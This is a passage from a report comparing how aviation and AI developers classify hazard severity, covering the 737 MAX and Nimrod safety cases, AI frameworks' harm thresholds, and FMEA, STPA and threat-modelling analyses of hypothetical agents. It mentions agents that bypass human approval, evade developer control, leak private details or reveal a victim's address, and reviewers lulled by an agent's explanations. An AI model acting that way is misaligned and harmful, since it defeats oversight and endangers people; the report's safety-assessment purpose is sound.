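The FAA also chartered an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, which published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Reuters reported the panel's finding that the documents Boeing submitted did not evaluate MCAS "as a complete and integrated function", which fits the way Boeing had assessed the sensor in one analysis and the stabiliser in another. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) reports that the panel also found Boeing had not adequately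 briefed regulators about the system. According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved to assess Boeing's work properly. The panel also found "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf.

KNKT linked the class to the crash most directly, concluding that the "major" rating led to a design that was inadequate for this failure. It also identified other causes. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, notes that KNKT's report lists nine contributing factors. For instance, a repair shop had probably miscalibrated the sensor, and an alert that should have shown the two sensors disagreeing did not work. When the FAA (2021) reviewed the aircraft's return to service, it listed the single sensor as the first safety issue and the repeated commands as the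 second.

### The RAF Nimrod

The RAF aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate the wider causes. Parallel Project Training has reprinted the executive summary of his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. He concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling in the air, collected in an enclosed bay and ignited on a very hot air duct. Manufacturers had introduced this dangerous arrangement in three steps, around 1969, 1979 and 1989.

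The safety case was supposed to catch flaws of this kind. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out its first two phases, and the Nimrod project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work ran from 2001 to 2005, and Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish".

BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire hazard from the duct, was in both groups. At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), the company accepted that there were failings in the work and apologised for them.

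The project team then rated the outstanding hazards itself and judged H73 "tolerable". The likelihood rating was wrong. Army Technology, a trade news site, reported that the team's leader later said the explosion had been graded "improbable". He thought it should have had a higher grade, which would have required further action. The severity does not seem to have been the problem, since Haddon-Cave describes H73 as a catastrophic fire hazard and nobody appears to have argued that a fire there would be mild.

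There was evidence against the "improbable" classification at the time. A hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call". But the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The FAA does not accept this kind of argument for airliners.

QinetiQ could have stopped this but didn't, largely because it failed to check the work. It never clarified its role, sent someone without an adequate briefing to the critical handover meeting, asked no searching questions there, and later signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of the reports. The project team had also failed to properly appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the case. The safety case nominally had the backing of three organisations, but neither QinetiQ nor the project team had read BAE Systems'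 work carefully.

### Four kinds of error

Both ratings allowed a hazard to pass with less attention than it needed, but for different reasons. The table lists four kinds of error, each with an invented example for the ambulance dispatch agent.

| Error | In the two cases | With the dispatch agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong severity | Boeing's pilots judged repeated MCAS activations no worse than one | The team treats a stoppage as an inconvenience, though a late ambulance can cost a life |
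| Wrong likelihood | The Nimrod project team accepted the fire as "improbable" | The team takes a few quiet months as proof that stoppages almost never happen |
| Wrong assumption about human recovery | Boeing expected pilots to recognise the fault and trim it out within seconds | The team expects dispatchers to switch to the telephone at once |
| Failure to reclassify after a change | Boeing kept "major" when MCAS could move the stabiliser about four times as far | The agent gains access to more settings and keeps its old class |

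The errors call for different checks. The sensor on the MAX already met the limit for a major failure, so better sensor statistics would not have prevented the crashes. A second opinion on severity would not have helped with the Nimrod if everyone already agreed that the fire would be catastrophic.

In the MAX case, the severity rating was wrong largely because Boeing wrongly assumed that pilots would recover from the failure, and the aviation scale makes that assumption hard to see. A rating of "major" can mean that a failure is mild, or that it is deadly but pilots will deal with it. Carmakers rate severity and controllability separately. Under their system, the entry for MCAS would have read something like "fatal, but nearly all crews can avoid the harm", and a reviewer could then have asked for the evidence about crews.

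H73 also had no severity class for some time, so no limit was set on its likelihood. In a summary, an unclassified hazard may look less alarming than one marked "catastrophic".

### Do safety cases invite the error?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the method is part of the problem. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to interpret ambiguous evidence as support. The writer of a safety case sets out to show that a system is safe. Leveson would rather analysts tried to show that it is unsafe, because they are then more likely to find ways it can fail.

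The Nimrod fits her argument well. People who already believed that the aircraft was safe had little reason to read the reports closely. Haddon-Cave still recommended keeping safety cases, but he wanted the Ministry of Defence to write them in-house, make them more focused and proportionate, and call them "Risk Cases", a name that at least reminds the writer to consider what could go wrong. In a statement that December, he welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases (Haddon-Cave, 2009, *Nimrod Review*).

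Practitioners tend to defend the safety case method and blame the way people carry it out. Britain's Military Aviation Authority (MAA) calls safety cases good practice in its manual on the subject, on the usual ground that the operator understands the system. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* concedes that safety cases are worthless unless safety is embedded in engineering and operations. It adds that the military had required them only since 2002, and that industries with a longer history of safety cases had wrestled with the same problem. Neither text answers Leveson directly. The practice of looking for defeaters, or reasons to doubt a claim, comes closer because it has reviewers do much of what she asks for.

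That answer is reasonable as long as the person looking for defeaters wants to find some. But the operator who understands the system best usually also wants to keep using it, and the MAA's argument does not address that.

The 737 MAX makes it harder to blame safety cases in particular, because whatever bias affected Boeing's assessment arose without a British-style safety case. Boeing followed the FAA's established process, with fixed severity classes and probability limits, but still relied on a convenient assumption, and its tests were too narrow to show whether that assumption was wrong.

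### What two disasters can show

The two cases show that experienced companies can seriously misclassify a hazard even with a written scale, a regulator or customer checking the work and, for the Nimrod, a paid independent adviser. They cannot show how common this is. Both are well documented because people died, and hazards that were classed too low but never caused an accident do not get public inquiries.

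Many classes that were set too low may have gone unnoticed. If sensors on the 737 MAX had failed at the rate in Boeing's fleet records, about once in ten million hours, the expected number of failures in the fleet's 500,000 flight hours would have been 0.05. At that rate, the odds were roughly 19 to 1 that the wrong class would have gone unnoticed for that long. A reviewer could have learned very little from a clean record over the same period about whether "major" was the right class.

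Hindsight also affects the findings, because investigators who know that an aircraft crashed find it easier to say that someone should have foreseen it. They had no reason to examine the many other ratings that Boeing and BAE Systems may have got right or set too high. To estimate how often developers class hazards too low, someone would have to draw a random sample of hazards, most of them from systems that never had an accident, and give them to new assessors who did not know the original class.

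## What do AI developers and lawmakers count as severe or catastrophic harm?

AI developers' safety policies tend to have one main cut-off for harm, whereas airliner manufacturers use five severity classes. The policies cover harm above the cut-off, usually called "severe" or "catastrophic", and leave lesser harm to other teams and rules. OpenAI's cut-off starts at thousands of deaths and California's law sets one at more than 50, while Google DeepMind has declined to give a number.

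### The definitions

In its Preparedness Framework, as updated in April 2025, OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The 2023 version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, had the same dollar figure but required only severe harm to, or the death of, "many individuals". A reader could have taken that to include 200 deaths, which clearly fall short of the current threshold.

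OpenAI uses a much lower cut-off for its legal duties. Its Frontier Governance Framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. OpenAI acknowledges that its two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently.

The lower figures follow SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which also counts serious injuries towards the 50. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. New York's RAISE Act originally set the threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, and later amendments brought it close to California's text. The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk without a number, by a model's significant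 impact on the EU market, or on things like public health and safety, when the effects can spread at scale. Developers can show compliance by signing the EU's Code of Practice and supplying their own framework, which leaves much of the threshold-setting to them.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, compare twelve developers' policies. They quote xAI's cut-off for misuse as more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Meta instead listed the outcomes it wanted to prevent, such as widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud. Anthropic's policy referred to "catastrophic harm", for which they report no figure. Companies revise these policies often, and in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the version they assessed.

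| Source | Smallest harm that counts | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E (US military) | One death, or $10 million | None |
| SB 53 (California) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion | A single incident, brought about in one of the listed ways |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion | A single incident; four categories of risk |
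| xAI, 2025 framework | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion | Weapons of mass destruction, or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | The area of capability must meet five criteria |
| Meta, 2025 framework | No number; a list of outcomes | The model must "uniquely enable" the scenario |
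| Google DeepMind, 2025 paper | Left open | Excludes harm that happens regularly |
| EU AI Act | No number | Effects that can spread at scale |

Across these three definitions, the financial thresholds rise faster than the death thresholds. MIL-STD-882E puts a $10 million loss in the same class as one death. California's thresholds equate to $20 million per death, and OpenAI's to about $100 million per death if "thousands" means 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion. A purely financial disaster must therefore be much larger, relative to a deadly one, to fall under OpenAI's main framework than to meet either of the other two definitions.

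### Why Google DeepMind left the line open

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's plans for very capable AI, Shah and colleagues (2025) call a harm severe if it is "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". This includes the permanent destruction of humanity but excludes harm that already happens regularly, such as a fatal crash of a self-driving car, since people already die in ordinary crashes. They deliberately leave the exact threshold between these cases open and write that society, not Google DeepMind, should set it.

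This has some merit, since a company that profits from a model should not decide alone how many deaths are tolerable. But Google still has to decide which abilities call for safeguards, and it can hardly do so without some view of which harms are bad enough. As Stelling and colleagues point out, a company that states no maximum risk still sets one through the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders find that limit hard to examine. They also found that no company documented a process for setting its risk tolerance. The companies have therefore not yet published a way for society to help set it. Almost all scored zero for seeking outside guidance on risk tolerance, while Google DeepMind scored 10%, for referring to research and to information from industry forums.

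Leaving out regular harm also mixes severity with likelihood. Suppose ambulance dispatch stopped twice a year in every large city and people died each time. An aviation engineer would treat a failure that deadly and frequent as urgent, but under Shah and colleagues' wording, its frequency would be a reason not to call it severe. This causes few problems in their paper, which uses the definition to set its scope and not to grade failures. It could cause more in a safety case, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers turned to this definition because the case had no formal one.

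### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI tracks an area of capability, such as cybersecurity, only if its risk of severe harm meets five criteria, which OpenAI based partly on Meta's framework. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Criterion | What it requires | A harm it could exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal route from frontier AI to severe harm | A harm whose route nobody has yet worked out |
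| Measurable | Tests can track the ability closely | A harm that depends on how thousands of agents interact in live use |
| Severe | A plausible scenario reaches the cut-off | An agent's mistake that kills 200 people |
| Net new | The harm was not achievable at that scale, at that cost or by that kind of person with the tools of 2021 | A stoppage that ordinary faulty software could also have caused |
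| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly put it right | Bad medical advice that shortens lives over several years until someone corrects it |

An area has to meet all five criteria, so a very severe harm can be excluded for a reason unrelated to its severity. For example, in April 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to its Research Categories, which it reviews periodically but does not measure for each covered release. It reasoned that the expertise is classified, that the physical barriers are high and that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. Those are fair reasons for not running a test, but in aviation a failure doesn't get a lower severity class because it is hard to test.

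OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in the same revision because it judged that persuasion did not fit the criteria. Fortune (2025) reported that the company's terms of service would instead restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and that the company would monitor for violations. OpenAI has since brought persuasion back in a separate document, its Frontier Governance Framework, which lists "harmful manipulation", including election interference, as one of four risks. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it.

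The "net new" criterion uses 2021 as its baseline, so harm from an AI agent that does an old job badly may never qualify. The payment and dispatch agents described earlier in this report are examples, because people and ordinary software were stopping payment services and delaying ambulances well before 2021.

### Capability thresholds rank models, not failures

Once a developer has chosen which harms to cover, it usually sets capability thresholds. Most of the twelve policies compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, include them. The thresholds' names can sound like severity classes, but they refer to what a model can do rather than how severe a harm is. For example, "Critical" is the second-highest severity category in MIL-STD-882E and the highest capability threshold at OpenAI.

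OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds both refer to the same severe harm. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of that harm, while a Critical model could create an unprecedented way for it to happen. In biology, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help someone with basic training create a known threat, and it can reach Critical by helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. The thresholds for AI self-improvement are based on how much a model speeds up AI research, not on casualties.

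Google's Critical Capability Levels work in much the same way. Google traces the main foreseeable routes from a model to severe harm, then sets each level at the minimum abilities a model would need to cause that harm (*Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026). Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 concern help with chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers novel ones.

A particular failure can be far more or less severe than the model's rank implies. A model at the Critical threshold might make a harmless error, such as getting a date wrong in a memo, while a model below every threshold might stop an ambulance service. Stopping the service takes no rare skill, and a less able model could well do it more often. Google's framework treats the risk from a model that reaches none of its levels as acceptable, because the model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to the harms in question.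 That reasoning is sensible for weapons but doesn't apply to a dispatch agent, though Google says its other safety practices cover other risks.

OpenAI first applied its top threshold in September 2026, when it classed its model Astra as Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*. The reason was that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The classification is very informative about Astra's abilities, but it doesn't show how many people would be hurt by a particular mistake by Astra in a particular hospital or bank.

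OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached Critical. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way after Astra had neared that threshold. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December 2026. Its September post on Astra still linked to its 2025 announcement of the existing version, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*. Later that month, OpenAI said it was also working on a framework to codify its safety-case practices. OpenAI therefore apparently judged its first Critical model under the 2025 framework, whose definition of severe harm still seems to be in force.

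Developers can also remove thresholds. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds but the final version from August 2025 did not. In July, xAI had released Grok 4, whose cyber abilities exceeded the draft's thresholds.

The consequences of reaching a threshold may depend on competitors. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. The reasoning is that OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm if people can get the same help elsewhere. A severity class has no such clause, because a brake failure is equally deadly whether or not a competitor's brakes also fail.

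### A failure that kills 200 people

Suppose the dispatch agent makes a mistake in a live setting, an engineer approves the change without spotting it, and ambulance dispatch stops across a region during a heatwave. Two hundred people die as a result. There are few other injuries, and economic damage is modest.

| Scale | Are 200 deaths enough? | Does this failure count? |
|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E | Yes, from one death | Yes, as catastrophic |
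| SB 53 | Yes, from 51 | Probably not, as the agent had approval and committed no crime |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Yes, from 51 | Probably not, as it fits none of the four categories well |
| xAI, 2025 framework | Yes, from 101 | No, as nobody used a weapon or attacked anything |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | No | No |
| Meta, 2025 framework | No number to compare | Only if it matches a listed outcome |
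| Google DeepMind, 2025 paper | Unclear | No, as the paper leaves mistakes out |
| EU AI Act | No number to compare | Unclear |

This failure would fall in the top class under both the military standard and the guidance for airliners, where the threshold is two deaths. Few of the AI definitions seem to cover it. The number of deaths is only part of the reason, since 200 would be enough under SB 53, RAISE (before or after its amendment), xAI's definition and one of OpenAI's two frameworks. The cause is the bigger obstacle, because these definitions mostly concern a person misusing a model or a model escaping control, and here a model got something wrong.

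Small changes to this scenario would change how the failure is classified. If the agent had bypassed the engineer's approval, the failure would look much more like a loss of control, which for OpenAI includes a model evading the controls of its developer or user. If an attacker had used a model to shut down the dispatch system, xAI's cut-off might apply. If the same 200 deaths had come from 100 separate stoppages with two deaths each, no single incident would come near 50 deaths, so none would meet SB 53's definition or OpenAI's matching one.

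Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, already makes severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and they expect it to work about as well for AI. Their example of a mistake is an agent that overloads a power line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. They concede that severe harm from mistakes is rare partly because "severe harm is a very high bar", and the argument would fail if the bar were one death. Their recommended measures include avoiding deployment where the stakes are extreme, which would rule out the dispatch agent if applied to it.

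### Severity without a rate

Airliner manufacturers pair each severity class with a tolerated rate, which for catastrophic failures is about once in a billion flight hours. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies' frameworks stated risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI gives a figure for severe harm but no acceptable probability, promising instead to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A complete statement might look like the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, which pairs 1,000 deaths with a limit of 10⁻⁷ per year.

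Each framework received a score from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Meta scored highest on setting a risk tolerance, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Almost all the others scored below 10%. Many companies did better at describing in words what they wanted to avoid. Meta scored 75% for its list of outcomes, but Google DeepMind scored only 10% because it referred to "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms.

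Two companies used schemes closer to those of older industries. Cohere rated the likelihood and severity of harms from low to very high, and NVIDIA scored risks by multiplying likelihood, severity and observability. Neither applied its ratings to worked-out scenarios, and no company published severity or probability scores for its scenarios. Despite its rating scale, Cohere ranked last overall because its framework lacked most of the other elements.

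The scores need some caution because Stelling and colleagues rated what the companies had written, and a company may do more or less than it publishes. Their criteria come from an earlier proposal led by Campos, who also co-wrote this assessment, and SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The choice between giving a passage 25% or 50% is also partly subjective. The central finding is more reliable because anyone can check whether a framework states an acceptable probability. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also describes a lack of clear methods for defining acceptable risk and notes that many frameworks do not explicitly link capabilities to their possible real-world effects.

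OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework goes a little further than the scored documents. OpenAI says there that it estimates both severity and probability for three of its four risk categories and considers both when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. But the framework gives no maximum probability either, so a reader cannot tell what estimate would have stopped a release.

### Should the cut-off be high?

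OpenAI defends its high threshold by arguing that the worst risks should get attention in proportion to their size. A company has a limited number of skilled evaluators, and its leaders have limited time. If the Safety Advisory Group had to review every failure that could kill one person, it would spend its time on products such as car accessories and medical chatbots, and might rush its review of a model that could help start a pandemic. OpenAI adds that its other safety work covers many harms below the threshold.

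I think Shah and colleagues offer a better argument because they explain why the two kinds of harm need different methods.

For most risks they favour "observe and mitigate", which means releasing a technology in stages, watching for problems, and tightening the safeguards where problems appear. Precautions taken too early can backfire, and they cite airline deregulation as a case where looser economic rules brought benefits without making flying less safe. Observe and mitigate fails when the first accident could be enormous or irreversible, so for severe harm a developer has to act before there is any accident to learn from. On this view, the cut-off for severe harm marks the point where learning from accidents is no longer acceptable.

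Aviation regulators require a manufacturer to show in advance that a crash killing 200 people is extremely improbable, rather than waiting for one and then adjusting the rules. A developer that sets its severity threshold at thousands of deaths, and handles lesser harms by observing and mitigating them, accepts accidents as a source of information in a way that an aircraft manufacturer may not.

A high threshold can also direct attention away from the larger risk. Suppose one failure would kill 5,000 people and happens once in 10,000 years, while another would kill 200 and happens once in 50 years. The first causes an average of 0.5 deaths a year (5,000 ÷ 10,000) and the second causes four (200 ÷ 50), but only the first reaches OpenAI's threshold. Defenders of the high threshold could reply that averages mean little for a disaster from which a society might never recover, which is a strong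 argument for human extinction but a weaker one for 5,000 deaths.

OpenAI still has usage rules on persuasion and people who investigate violations, so critics go too far in its case when they also worry that no one is responsible for harms below the bar. But OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, so the framework's capability thresholds, reports to the Safety Advisory Group and oversight by a board committee no longer apply to it. Someone is probably still working on persuasion risks, but outsiders have fewer commitments to hold the company to.

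A developer can keep a high threshold for its top severity class and add lower classes. Google moved towards this in April 2026 by introducing Tracked Capability Levels for "significant" risks, which may appear at lower levels of ability than "severe" ones. A model that reaches either a Tracked or a Critical Capability Level gets an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards, but only the Critical level also calls for a safety case. Older industries similarly ask for more evidence as the stakes rise. So far the new levels cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and risks from AI research and misalignment, so a failure such as a dispatch agent mistakenly stopping ambulances would still have no class.

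## How are an AI system's possible failures found before they are classed?

A failure that nobody has listed gets no severity class, so nobody limits its rate or asks for evidence about it. The starting point of a search affects which failures it finds. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which Boeing did not have to do for MCAS, starts from the system's components. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from commands that could be unsafe, and threat modelling starts from an adversary or a feared outcome.

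To compare them, suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent. The agent is a language model with two tools, one that reads account data such as orders and addresses, and one that issues refunds. A supervisor must approve any refund over $200 and can switch the agent off.

### Starting from components

In an FMEA, the analyst lists the components and the ways each could fail. For each failure, the analyst works out the effect and how anyone would notice it, then rates the severity and proposes a control. A few rows for the shop might look like this.

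| Component | How it fails | Effect | How anyone would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account-data tool | Returns an error | The customer waits | The agent sees the error |
| Account-data tool | Returns the wrong order | The agent refunds the wrong amount | Perhaps a complaint |
| Refund tool | Pays, but reports that it didn't | The agent pays again | The accounts don't balance that night |
| Language model | Misreads the returns policy | The agent refuses a refund the shop owes | A complaint |

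An analyst can easily fill in the last column too optimistically, for example by writing "the agent will notice" beside the wrong order. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports trials of agents whose tools sometimes failed. The agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of 936 trials, but treated a plausible wrong value as one in only 58.8% of 374. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the tool had worked, so some of the apparent detections may have been false alarms.

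FMEA examines parts thoroughly, but engineers developed it for hardware. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that hardware methods assume random failures, which software doesn't have, and that FMEA covers only component defects, so it needs to be part of a wider assessment. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes a broader "AI-FMEA" that includes training data, attackers, governance and human problems such as unclear escalation paths. This should catch more failures, although the analyst still looks only for things that have gone wrong in the listed places.

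Harm can also occur when every tool works. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, describe a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent correctly moves the meeting but discloses the appointment in its email to colleagues. An analyst could record this as a failure of the language model, but a list of components would not prompt them to look for it.

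The refund agent could do something worse even when the login, the data and the refund are all correct. Suppose a customer has left a violent partner who can still log in to the account they shared. The partner asks about a refund, and the agent confirms the customer's new address.

### Starting from unsafe commands

Nancy Leveson, who has criticized safety cases, developed STPA. It treats accidents as the result of inadequate control, which can occur even when no part is broken. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes four stages of STPA.

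The analyst first lists the losses that people want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. For the shop, the losses include injury to a customer and stolen money. One hazard is that the agent has revealed a customer's address to someone who could use it to hurt them.

Next, the analyst draws the control structure, which shows who gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back. The supervisor can approve a refund or switch off the agent, and receives a daily report. The agent commands the two tools and receives their results.

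In the third stage, the analyst takes each command and considers four ways it could be unsafe.

| | "Issue a refund" | "Show account data" |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | A customer can't pay a bill | A customer can't see that a stranger has used the account |
| Given when it causes harm | A fraudster gets the money | A violent former partner learns an address |
| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The money goes out before the supervisor decides | The agent shows the data before checking identity |
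| Given for the wrong duration | Monthly repayments continue after the shop has paid its debt | The data stays on a shared screen after the customer leaves |

The address problem now has its own cell, which the analyst reaches by asking when showing correct data would be harmful.

The last stage is to work out why an unsafe command might occur. Suppose the agent misreads a new policy and overpays 40 refunds an hour by $50 each. The supervisor learns of this from the daily report 12 hours later, when the shop has already lost 40 × 12 × $50 = $24,000. The fault lies in the delay, because no single refund reached the approval limit and the off switch worked as soon as the supervisor used it.

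STPA takes time but doesn't necessarily need a large team. Mylius cites a Google pilot in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They identified defects, and if Google had known about them in advance, it could probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

Doshi and colleagues adapt the method to agents by asking what each affected person values and treating its opposite as a loss. If a calendar user values privacy, for instance, a leak is a loss. They turn the resulting requirements into rules that software outside the agent would enforce, such as blocking private details from outgoing emails. In a formal model of the calendar agent, a checking program quickly found leaks when the rules were absent and found none when they were applied, though it explored only limited sequences of steps. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the enforcement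 software for real agents, and they restricted the approach to agents with a narrow task because precise requirements are hard to write for a general-purpose agent.

### Starting from an adversary or a feared outcome

In threat modelling, the analyst lists people who might want to misuse the system, then considers what each wants, what access they have and what would stop them. The shop's list might include a fraudster who wants refunds for goods he has kept and an employee who wants to sell customer data. The analyst can instead start from an outcome, such as the theft of every customer's data, and work backwards to the events that would have to happen first. Google sets its Critical Capability Levels in much the same way.

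The main advantage is that the analyst accounts for repeated attempts. If a safeguard fails once in 1,000 attempts, a customer who triggers it by accident will rarely get past it. But someone who tries 2,000 times has about an 86% chance of getting past it at least once (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰), assuming the attempts are independent. An FMEA that used the accidental rate would badly understate that likelihood.

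The drawback of threat modelling is that many failures have no adversary. Nobody wanted the shop to overpay its customers, and nobody attacked the calendar agent. Khlaaf distinguishes security, which protects a system from its surroundings, from safety, which protects the surroundings from the system. She would keep threat modelling as one part of a wider safety assessment.

The next table gives a rough judgement of what each method would find at the shop. A good analyst could find more with any of them.

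| Failure | FMEA | STPA | Threat modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The account-data tool returns the wrong order | Yes | Yes, as bad feedback | Unlikely |
| The supervisor switches off the agent too late | Unlikely | Yes | Unlikely |
| A violent former partner learns an address | Only if someone thinks of it | Yes | Only if the partner is on the list of adversaries |
| A fraudster makes hundreds of small false claims | Unlikely | Partly | Yes |
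| Supervisors gradually stop checking refunds | Partly | Partly | Unlikely |

None of the methods deals well with the last failure, because it doesn't happen at a single moment. For such cases, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used another method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, in which the analyst looks at how ordinary variations in people's work could combine to cause harm. In one of their examples, reviewers who read an agent's explanation alongside its code may end up confirming the explanation instead of judging the code. A supervisor who reads the agent's reasons for a refund could make the same mistake.

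### Military severity categories for general-purpose models

Khlaaf's report adapts the US military's system safety standard to AI. She wrote it for the security company Trail of Bits in March 2023, so its examples are from the time of GPT-3. It appeared as a preprint in June 2026. Its severity table builds on a framework for code-writing models that she and four colleagues published in 2022.

| Category | Definition |
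|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | Death, permanent total disability, direct harm, significant loss of systems or assets, or irreversible significant environmental damage |
| 2. Critical | Incitement, manipulation, radicalisation or discrimination that may cause mental or physical harm; a consequential error affecting many people; reversible significant environmental damage; or considerable loss of assets |
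| 3. Major | Injury or a consequential error affecting a few people, reversible environmental damage, or moderate loss of assets |
| 4. Minor | Injury or a consequential error with no long-term harm, minimal environmental damage, or negligible loss of assets |

The table covers harms that the military standard doesn't mention, such as discrimination, but some of its terms are looser. It has no dollar limits, and "direct harm" in the top category could include almost any injury.

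An assessor combines the category with a letter for frequency: A (frequent), B (probable), C (occasional), D (remote) or E (improbable). The resulting hazard risk index runs from 1A to 4E. The index table keeps the military names "marginal" and "negligible" for categories 3 and 4, so recording only the word could cause confusion. The table doesn't show which codes a developer may accept.

Khlaaf includes one rated hazard in her template.

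| Field | Entry for hazard H1 |
|---|---|
| Source | Design, in the training of the model |
| Hazard | The training data does not properly represent some groups of people |
| Trigger | Someone uses a skin cancer classifier on non-white skin |
| Setting | Human health; the end user; training data; race |
| Potential effect | A higher risk that the classifier misses a cancer or labels it benign |
| Hazard risk index | 2B (critical, probable) |

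A missed skin cancer can kill, and death belongs in category 1. Khlaaf may have graded the usual outcome, or assumed that a doctor would catch the error. The template has no column for the reasoning, so a reader can't tell which. The likelihood rating of "B" is also hard to check, because Khlaaf leaves methods for estimating likelihood outside the scope of her report. The row is only an illustration, but it shows that a hazard can look well documented even when a reviewer has no way to test its class.

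The "setting" fields come from what Khlaaf calls an operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which a system should work properly. Assessors go through combinations of settings, users and other categories, looking for hazards in each. For a model with no defined use, she considers the task intractable because there are too many applications. She proposes assessing each intended use separately, which would be easy enough for the refund agent but far harder for the model it runs on.

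### STPA on frontier AI

Mylius reviewed developers' safety frameworks in 2025 and found that they mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but described no systematic way of identifying hazards. He applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to a published sketch of a safety case and concluded that the method can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) contains prompts to help analysts work out how people could lose control of an AI system. The prompts cover each part of a simple control loop, such as the controller and the sensors. Barrett and colleagues warn that their work does not yet fully cover systems with several AI agents or systems that improve themselves.

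Carlucci and colleagues studied a generic AI developer, reconstructed from public documents, whose staff use a coding agent. Many of their findings concern the organisation. The documents named someone with authority to expand a model's deployment, but no one with authority to reduce it and no one responsible for assessing catastrophic risk. Someone inside a real company may well assess that risk, but an outsider can't confirm it.

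Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rate severity or likelihood. They argued that ratings need data on incidents and workloads that only developers have, and that numbers based on public documents would seem more reliable than they are. They also expect other analysts to draw different control structures and find different hazards. A systematic method records the choices behind a list of hazards but doesn't guarantee that the list is complete.

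These studies are encouraging but come from a small group of researchers. Fillingham worked on both of the later papers, and Mylius commented on both. None of the three shows that a developer who used STPA had fewer accidents.

### Why alignment safety cases start from chosen hazards

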